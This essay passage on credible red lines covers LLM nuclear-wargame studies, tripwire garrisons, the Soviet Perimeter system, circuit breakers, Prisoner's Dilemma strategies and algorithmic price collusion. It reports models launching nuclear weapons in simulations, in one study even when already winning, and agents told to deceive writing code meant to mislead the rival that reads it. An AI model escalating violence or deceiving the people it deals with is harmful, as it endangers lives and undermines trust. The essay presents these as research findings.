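Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lowering it made the results less variable and less violent. The two prompts each added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, and told the model to write private thoughts before it acted. No nuclear actions occurred with the de-escalation prompt. They had already been rare, averaging 0.08 per nation per game, or about six in total across the ten original runs.

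Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can easily change a model's behaviour, but they come from one small model, and the game didn't measure whether nations achieved their aims. All eight nations also ran on the same model with the same prompt, so the game didn't test how a government's calm model would fare against a rival's aggressive one. GPT-5.2's four defeats suggest that the calm model may do badly.

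League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the players' goals matter most to escalation. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The third gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

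The result is striking, but the experiment was very small. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't name the models. They also note that their game, unlike Payne's, had no menu of moves and at first no assigned goals, and they can't say which difference mattered. The third version does suggest that nuclear escalation doesn't require a menu. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games on a single model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

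Goals can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same goal behave very differently. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make the last move in a ten-round game between two fictional countries, with the first nine rounds fixed. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, a launch would win immediately, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win.

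In one version of the crisis, the model's side held 55 percent of the disputed resource to its opponent's 10 percent and would have won without launching. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of the English prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later relative of the model in Payne's study, launched in 40 percent. When Touchent kept the crisis the same but told Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, which it was presumably already doing, the rate rose to 93 percent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

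The result for GPT-5.2 also complicates Payne's account, in which the model abandons restraint when defeat is certain. Here it launched while winning comfortably. The absence of retaliation may have mattered more than the prospect of defeat, or the model may have treated the exercise as a board game, which is how the prompt presented it.

### One model in three experiments

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found calmer results in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear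 weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns | 1 game in 6 |
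| Payne, deadline | Up to 12, 15 or 20 turns | 8 games in 8 |
| Touchent | One last move, no retaliation possible | 93 to 100% of runs |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, since a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one, but a government that relied on the first row would badly misjudge what the same model might do in the last. The first study also found that adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike made some models choose nuclear options more often, by up to 8 percentage points. The country being advised had a larger effect. Together, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear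 policy rather than bias.

None of these studies measured people in the same situations, so they can't show whether the models are more dangerous than human leaders. Their results are also going out of date quickly. The newest model Jensen and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of Payne's game with models released since the spring. His findings about particular models may therefore be a poor guide to the ones governments could use now.

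The sensitivity to wording makes it harder for a defender to make its red line credible by publishing the rule its software follows. If that software is a language model, a challenger could predict little from the model's name alone. It would also need the exact prompt, the temperature setting and the language in which the model reasons, and even then it could not be sure of the response. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, the models that Jensen and colleagues tested switched between a nuclear and a non-nuclear option across runs in which only the order of the options changed.

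A lower temperature might make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

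## Responses committed in advance: tripwire troops, automatic launch and trading halts

A defender could avoid the unpredictability of language models by fixing its response before a crisis, so that nobody has to decide anything when the challenger crosses the line. The challenger could then no longer hope that the defender would back down. But the defender would also give up the chance to reconsider, which Kennedy used when he held back the reprisal for the lost U-2. Governments have tried to commit themselves in advance with soldiers and nuclear weapons, and stock exchanges do it with rules that halt trading.

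### The garrison in Berlin

Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought the Soviet Union had not dared to attack because those deaths would have put American pride and reputation at stake.

Archives opened since then cast doubt on his explanation. According to *The Truth About Tripwires*, neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the years before the Berlin Wall intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German leaders discussed how to stop people leaving for the West and whether to close the routes into the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. So the garrison did not stop a planned invasion, though it may be one reason why nobody planned one.

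Reiter and Poast find a better test in Korea, where the number of American troops changed sharply within a year. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were stationed there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities". By September North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained, which American officials privately called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and insisted that it be over before the Americans could "come to their senses".

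The United States did fight in 1950, as Stalin had feared. He accepted that risk because he expected North Korea to win first. A tripwire commits the defender to respond after losing the garrison, which may not deter an attacker who expects to hold the territory by then. Korea is an imperfect test, however, because the few American troops there in 1950 were left over from a withdrawal, not placed there as a warning. Between Stalin's two decisions, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China.

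The German generals of 1914 reasoned similarly about Belgium. They expected an invasion to bring Britain into the war but planned one anyway, because they thought British troops would arrive too late to save Belgium or France. Stationing a few British soldiers on the border, where their deaths would guarantee British entry, would only have confirmed what the generals already expected. Reiter and Poast go further and argue that a British force large enough to slow the advance might have prevented the First World War. That is much harder to establish, since Britain had no troops in Belgium and the generals never had to decide whether to attack such a force.

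### Do soldiers' deaths commit a government to fight?

Schelling's argument also assumes that soldiers' deaths would create pressure for war at home. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and recruitment to the US Navy fell by 15 percent. The United States eventually withdrew after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. None of these men was guarding a close ally against invasion, so the cases show only that American deaths are not enough by themselves to create a demand for war.

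The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the idea with surveys. In Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), they describe an online experiment in which 1,200 participants each read five pairs of scenarios where one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 details, including whether American troops were stationed in the victim's country, to estimate each detail's effect separately.

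| Change in the scenario | Approximate change in support for US intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim's country, instead of none | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops, instead of none | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | +5 points |
| Even odds of success, instead of near certainty | −6 points |
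| Success unlikely, instead of nearly certain | −15 points |
| Several thousand US casualties expected, instead of several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, instead of several hundred | −17 points |

A small force added as much support as a large one, as tripwire theory predicts. But three points is very little for a commitment that is supposed to leave no choice but to respond. An attacker could reduce support by several times that amount by making the war look long or hopeless. The main limitation is that nobody had attacked the troops in these scenarios, so the survey measured the effect of their presence but not of their deaths.

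Musgrave and Ward then ran experiments that included such attacks. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports that attacks on American contingents abroad raised support for escalation only modestly. Respondents' answers fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation. That weakens the commitment further, because a single air strike might satisfy that wish without saving the ally. Their published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

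Real deaths, reported with names and photographs, might move people more than deaths described in a survey. The surveys also measure what Americans say they want, whereas deterrence depends on what a foreign government expects them to want. Even so, a garrison seems to be a poor way to remove the later decision, because losing it changes the pressures on a president but still leaves the president to decide whether to respond.

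### Perimeter, the secret half-automatic system

The Soviet Union came closer to removing the choice with Perimeter, a Cold War system also known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

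Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic and hard to set off by mistake. A false radar warning would not have been enough, because the system required both explosions and a failed link. Even then, the official in the bunker could have refused to launch.

Moscow did not announce Perimeter, which became widely known only in the 1990s. Until then, like any secret tripwire, it couldn't have deterred an American first strike. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union makes the same mistake, and its doomsday machine destroys the world before Moscow has announced it. But even a secret system could have reduced the pressure on a Soviet leader to fire immediately on an uncertain warning of attack, because retaliation could follow even after his death.

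### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A state that announced an automatic nuclear response might look like the driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, two with the public and one with members of Parliament. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and was warning NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there.

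All participants first read a vague version, in which President Putin issued the warning and mentioned that Russian sensors could detect a violation, but did not say what would follow. They then read an explicit version, in which Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form of the explicit version, a human kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning system detected the missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one of the two forms, while the MPs read both in random order.

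These experiments compare an explicit threat with a vague one, which the earlier work on audience costs and costly signals did not. In the first survey, 35 percent of participants thought after the vague threat that Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after the explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The difference was smaller among the MPs, whose average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from about 34 to about 39 percent.

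The forbidden acts were the same in every version, so this is evidence about making the response explicit, not about drawing the line more precisely. The explicit threat also differed in more than clarity, because it introduced a nuclear punishment and included a statement that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Either addition could have frightened people. An explicit threat of a conventional response would have helped to separate these effects, but Schwartz and Horowitz had no room to include one. They also found a disadvantage for the side making the threat, since the explicit versions increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

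The comparison between automated and human-controlled threats is cleaner, because both were explicit and both came with confirmation from intelligence agencies.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
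| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the human-controlled one. The nine-point difference among MPs amounts to about ten people. On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' average answer differed by only 0.18 between the two threats.

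Oddly, automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down in public. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and with so few MPs, the result may also be partly due to chance.

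Participants in all three experiments were told as fact that Russia had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would be much less certain. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and explain why a state would find it hard to prove that it had automated its launch system. Leaders dislike giving up control, so others may doubt that they have done so. A state would be unlikely to publish the system's source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. If automation makes threats more effective, a state also has a reason to claim it has such a system without taking the risk of building one.

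They argue that the claim may work even if the other side only half believes it. In the first survey, automation added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of a launch when people were sure of it. As a rough estimate, then, it might add about 3 points for a government that thinks there is a one in four chance that the claim is true. Unless it was bluffing, the state making the threat would have to accept the danger of a false trigger for as long as the system was on, in exchange for that small gain in credibility.

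### Circuit breakers and the pull of a known threshold

Stock exchanges have much more experience with automatic responses. A market-wide circuit breaker is a published rule that stops all trading when prices move by a set amount in a day. It applies to everyone, including trading programs that react to each other's sales faster than a person can follow. American exchanges measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day.

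China introduced its own version at the start of 2016, using an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5 percent in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped. Within minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7 percent. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

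After the first halt, the American rule allowed a much larger further fall than the Chinese rule before trading stopped again. If an index starts the day at 4,000, the Chinese rule halts trading at 3,800 and closes the market at 3,720, after a further fall of 80 points, or 2.1 percent of the index's value at the first halt. The American rule pauses trading at 3,720 and again at 3,480, after a further fall of 240 points, or 6.5 percent.

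Suppose an investor in Shanghai has to sell shares that day to repay a loan. When trading restarts after the first halt, the investor knows that another small fall will close the market until the next morning, so it makes sense to sell immediately, even at a poor price. Thousands of others reason the same way, and their sales cause the closure they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

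Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and poor economic news, and nobody can observe how the same two days would have gone without the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as prices approach the threshold. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang reports that having a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach the level that triggers it. The published version adds an empirical analysis that supports the model's predictions, but it doesn't conclude that circuit breakers are always harmful.

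Research on the Chinese halts reached similar conclusions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that they failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to reflect new information and contributed to greater volatility. Individual investors dominate that market, so the magnet effect evidently doesn't require trading programs, although programs could make it faster. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small sample of stocks that hit their own upper price limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of the circuit breaker's threshold, though other measures may show a smaller increase.

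The American levels were tested hardest in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 reached the 7 percent level on four days but never reached 13 percent. The wider gap between the levels may have helped, though the US central bank was also intervening heavily. Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, questioned whether the market needed to pause so often when it was responding to a real shock.

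A circuit breaker differs from a red line in three ways. It stops buyers and sellers alike, so it punishes nobody in particular. Exchanges and regulators, rather than a rival, set the threshold for the whole market. And a single trader can't prevent the fall by not selling, whereas a state considering an invasion can prevent it by keeping its army at home.

Still, a threshold can create the same incentive in a conflict if crossing it takes away the chance to act. Cold War strategists expected this of American short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, which commanders might have had to fire quickly before an attacker destroyed them. The power company could create a similar incentive by announcing that it would cut all traffic from the challenger's state after a third intrusion. An intruder on its second visit would then have a reason to do everything it came for, perhaps including damage it would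 otherwise have put off.

### Distance, pauses and the power to cancel

China's 15-minute halt was as long as the American one, so a pause alone is not enough to calm a market. The second Chinese threshold was so close to the first that investors could use the pause only to prepare to sell. The Estonian scenario has no gap between thresholds, because the first NATO missile or aircraft triggers a nuclear launch. A defender that wants an automatic response to calm a crisis needs a mild first step and a wide enough gap before the next one for the challenger to change course.

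Changing the trigger may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trade when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, and finds in a model that this weakens the magnet effect. For a power company, the equivalent might be to respond to a sudden burst of network activity rather than to a fixed number of intrusions.

A pause of a few seconds can be enough to halt a fall in prices when trading programs are reacting mainly to each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading removed around a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading in a leading stock-index contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

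People need more time to decide, and they need reliable information. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile. The Soviet Union also used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it overestimated the risk because its operators fed it data that confirmed their fears. Its inflated estimates contributed to a decision that year to raise the readiness of Soviet nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. More time would have done little to help an official who relied on such a program.

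The power to cancel protects against mistakes but weakens the commitment. China dropped its rule after four days and reopened the market, but nobody can recall a launched nuclear missile. The two public surveys hint at how much credibility a threat loses when it can be cancelled. In the first, participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second because a real system might well include an override. People still found the automated threat more believable than the human-controlled one, but it no longer made them clearly less willing to cross the line. The change in wording may not be the cause, since the surveys used different people and were five months apart.

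Automation is much safer for stopping an action than for starting one. A mistaken trading halt stops trading for 15 minutes, while a mistaken launch could destroy a city. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. China and the United States have already agreed informally to keep decisions about nuclear use under human control. Similarly, the agent guarding the power company could disconnect an intruder automatically but leave any attack on foreign servers to an official. If the intruder turned out to be the company's own backup software, the company could reconnect it.

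## Agents that answer each other by rule

Two software agents that deal with each other every day can apply rules of the form "if you do this, I do that" to every exchange, whereas a circuit breaker responds to only one event. Game theorists have long studied such rules in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose two states each have an agent that could enter the other's power grid. In every round, each agent stays out or intrudes, without knowing what the other will do. If both stay out, each state gets 3 points, and if both intrude, each gets 1. If only one intrudes, its state gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, intruding earns a state more points whatever the other side does, so both agents intrude and each state gets 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists call staying out "cooperation" and intruding "defection".

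Repetition changes this, because an agent can make its next move depend on what the other has done:

- Grim trigger cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects forever.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other side's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but forgives some defections at random.

Each of these rules is a red line with all four parts specified. The forbidden act is an intrusion, the record of earlier rounds reveals a crossing, the response is an intrusion in return, and the program decides. Two agents using any of these rules cooperate in every round if neither makes a mistake.

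### How one mistake spreads

Suppose that each agent has a 5 percent chance in every round of doing the opposite of what its rule prescribes. Both avoid a mistake in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, of rounds. Cooperation between two grim-trigger agents therefore lasts about ten rounds on average, and the chance that it survives twenty is 0.9025 to the power of 20, or about 13 percent. After the first mistake, both sides try to intrude in every round.

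Two tit-for-tat agents echo a single mistake back and forth:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays out | Stays out | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Intrudes by mistake | Stays out | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | Stays out | Intrudes | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Intrudes | Stays out | 5 and 0 |

The two agents keep taking turns, averaging 2.5 points each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks them both into defection. In the long run, half of all their moves are intrusions, the same share as if they chose each move by tossing a coin.

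Forgiveness stops the echo of retaliation, but too much of it lets an opponent profit from defecting. Suppose generous tit-for-tat forgives a share q of defections. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which would lose it 3 points. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, which means q can be at most one third. An opponent that always defects averages 1 + 4q points, which exceeds the 3 it would get from cooperating only if q is above one half, so keeping q to one third also prevents constant defection from paying.

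This calculation assumes that mistakes are very rare and that the game has no foreseeable end. If 5 percent of moves go wrong, the limit falls to about 30 percent. The long-run results for two agents using the same rule, with 5 percent errors, are:

| Rule | Share of moves that are cooperative | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5% | 1.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% | 74% | 2.67 |
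| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one third | 87.5% | 2.86 |

Grim trigger threatens the heaviest punishment available in this game, and it does worst when players make errors. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, similarly find that unforgiving rules earn less than forgiving ones when players are patient and rarely make mistakes. But according to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), forgiveness fails when exploiters already dominate the population or when cooperation is worth too little.

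Another forgiving rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 points and changes it after getting 1 or 0. Two agents using it recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that the rule can displace generous tit-for-tat as strategies evolve. With these payoffs, however, an opponent that always defects alternates between 5 and 1 points, averaging 3, which is as much as it would get by cooperating.

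### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members, unlike the agents described so far, cannot see each other's moves. The firms restrict their output to keep the price high, but each one sees only the market price, which falls if a member secretly sells more or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms start a price war, and after a fixed time they return to restricted output.

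In equilibrium no firm cheats, yet price wars break out when demand is weak. The firms may be fairly sure that nobody has broken the agreement, but cheating would become profitable if they stopped punishing low prices for that reason.

Suppose each of two firms earns 3 a month under the agreement, 1 in a price war and 5 in a month when it cheats alone. The price falls below the set level in 10 percent of months if nobody cheats and in 50 percent if one firm does. If the firms are very patient, a three-month price war is slightly too short to deter cheating, but a four-month war is enough. With four-month wars, they average ten months of agreement before each war, so they spend 29 percent of their time punishing each other even though neither has cheated.

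A state that can't tell a foreign intruder from faulty software would also sometimes punish the innocent. The firms in Green and Porter's model can tolerate such false triggers because a price war ends and the firms survive it.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to retaliate

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported that pricing algorithms could learn to punish price cuts without anyone programming or announcing a rule. Two programs set prices for competing firms, choosing from 15 prices and remembering only the last price each had set. They learned by trial and error to charge well above the competitive level. When the economists forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round, the rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), discussing a similar algorithm, points out that grim trigger,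 which never stops punishing, could not return to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 such pairs and found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of them, and a one-round undercut lost money in 92 percent. They then switched off the learning and tested whether the programs had really learned to deter:

- After a forced price increase, which should have been welcome, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs.
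- When the opponent played grim trigger and started at the high price, 77 percent of the programs undercut it within four rounds and lost its cooperation for good.
- When programs from different training runs met, most of the extra margin disappeared. On a scale from 0 (competitive prices) to 1 (monopoly prices), the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- The best possible plan of deviation, as opposed to a single undercut, would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

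Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program ever tries the profitable deviations. The response to price increases does not by itself rule out deterrence, since a rule may punish any departure from the agreed price, and in Green and Porter's model punishment can occur without a departure. The profitable deviations are harder to reconcile with deterrence. However, a firm could exploit them fully only if it knew its rival's program exactly and the rival stopped learning. The gain also shrank to 10.4 percent in five pairs that, as in the original study, trained until their behaviour was stable.

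A newer type of algorithm may learn more effective punishments. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, let programs choose any price instead of one from a short list. In 36 percent of his simulations, learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable, though longer deviations might still be profitable in some of these. The dispute over whether such punishments keep prices high also matters for regulators. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to prevent collusion by dismantling the learned punishments, but this may not lower prices if something else keeps them high.

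A learned response is harder for a challenger to deal with than a vague warning. The challenger can discover the line only by crossing it, and may see the same response to a concession as to an attack.

### Programs that read each other

Software can also do the reverse and disclose its rule completely. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate this with his CliqueBot, which fits in four lines:

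```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise, each player gets 3 points, even if they meet only once. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1 point, because the opponent's program defects. The red line is exact, and the challenger can check it by reading the code, without needing a costly signal or a record of past conduct.

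But CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs from its own. If one player's copy has an extra blank line or a different name for a variable, both programs defect, even though they contain the same rule. A routine software update on one side could therefore start a conflict.

Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one. Differences in wording between the programs don't matter. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

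Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Consider the statement "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs can find it within the limit.

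The same logic works against CupodBot, a friendlier-sounding program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. When two CupodBots meet, each can prove by the same kind of argument that both will defect, so both do. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by showing that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which leaves CupodBot with nothing.

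Searching through those proofs is far too slow in practice. A program could instead run a copy of its opponent to see what the opponent does, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that a program sometimes cooperate at random without simulating anything, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, in which analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The paper instead proposes a game in which players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model reads and applies them. Two players can then recognise each other's conditional promises even if the wording differs. The drawback is that the outcome again depends on how the model interprets a sentence, a problem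 that code was supposed to avoid.

### Language models as readers of rules

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had uninformative names, misjudging about 29 of them. It was right 84 percent of the time when the researchers had scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. The models also made more mistakes with programs that use randomness, as generous tit-for-tat does when deciding whether to forgive.

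In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote their own programs over ten rounds, and each could read the program its opponent had submitted in the previous round. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first round, and afterwards the agents adapted to what they had already seen. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code meant mainly to mislead its reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Even so, a challenger may learn little from a published rule if the defender can replace it before the next encounter.

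### The 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play the repeated game with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Models from OpenAI and Google played in seven tournaments, joined by one from Anthropic in the last. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short reason for each. Most tournaments also included ten classic strategies, including the three above. Between phases, successful strategies multiplied and weak ones died out.

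Every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round, which Payne and Alloui-Cros set at 10, 25 or 75 percent. This changes how much forgiveness is safe, because a punishment due in the next round deters less if that round may never come. The limit becomes 1 − 2/(3c), where c is the chance of another round. The table compares it with how often the more advanced models cooperated immediately after the other side had exploited them:

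| Tournament | Limit | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 26% | 3.4% | 15.5% | |
| 25% chance of ending | 11% | 1.7% | 18.5% | |
| All three models, 10% chance of ending | 26% | 9.1% | 47.3% | 62.6% |

By this standard, OpenAI's model was too forgiving in two of the three tournaments, and Claude was far too forgiving in the only one it entered. Claude still did fairly well in that tournament, growing from four of the 20 agents to five, while OpenAI's model shrank from four to three. Most of their opponents were cooperative models that rarely took advantage of them. The comparison is also rough, since the models didn't follow a fixed rule and their forgiveness may have varied with the opponent.

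When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, even grim trigger can't deter defection, because the match is usually over before the punishment begins. Under this condition, Gemini cooperated in 2.2 percent of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7 percent and died out. When the researchers instead kept adding an agent that moved at random, both models forgave more often, a sensible adjustment to noise.

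These results come from small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku in the table), and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the core tournaments only once. The models knew the payoffs and the chance of the game ending, and their moves were always carried out as chosen. Other studies find a similar tendency to cooperate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons with people and finds that language models are often fairer or more cooperative than human players, or closer to the game-theoretic prediction. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) observed cooperation in two economic games when the models played several rounds and both sides could gain. No model chose to concede in the nuclear simulations, where one side's gain was the other's loss.

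### Private weights and acts without labels

A state would rarely let a rival read its agent as completely as Tennenholtz's players can read each other's programs. Developers usually keep the weights of their best models private, and even with the weights, nobody can yet extract a rule like CliqueBot's. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside doesn't rule out such hidden changes, since the agent could behave differently in any situation the tests didn't cover.

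Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs and measured how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent confident in their opponent, full cooperation was impossible with 47 percent of the uncertainty removed and appeared in every simulation with 48 percent removed. When programs required certainty, they fully cooperated only under complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but a defender that requires certainty may miss cooperation that a slightly less cautious one could have had.

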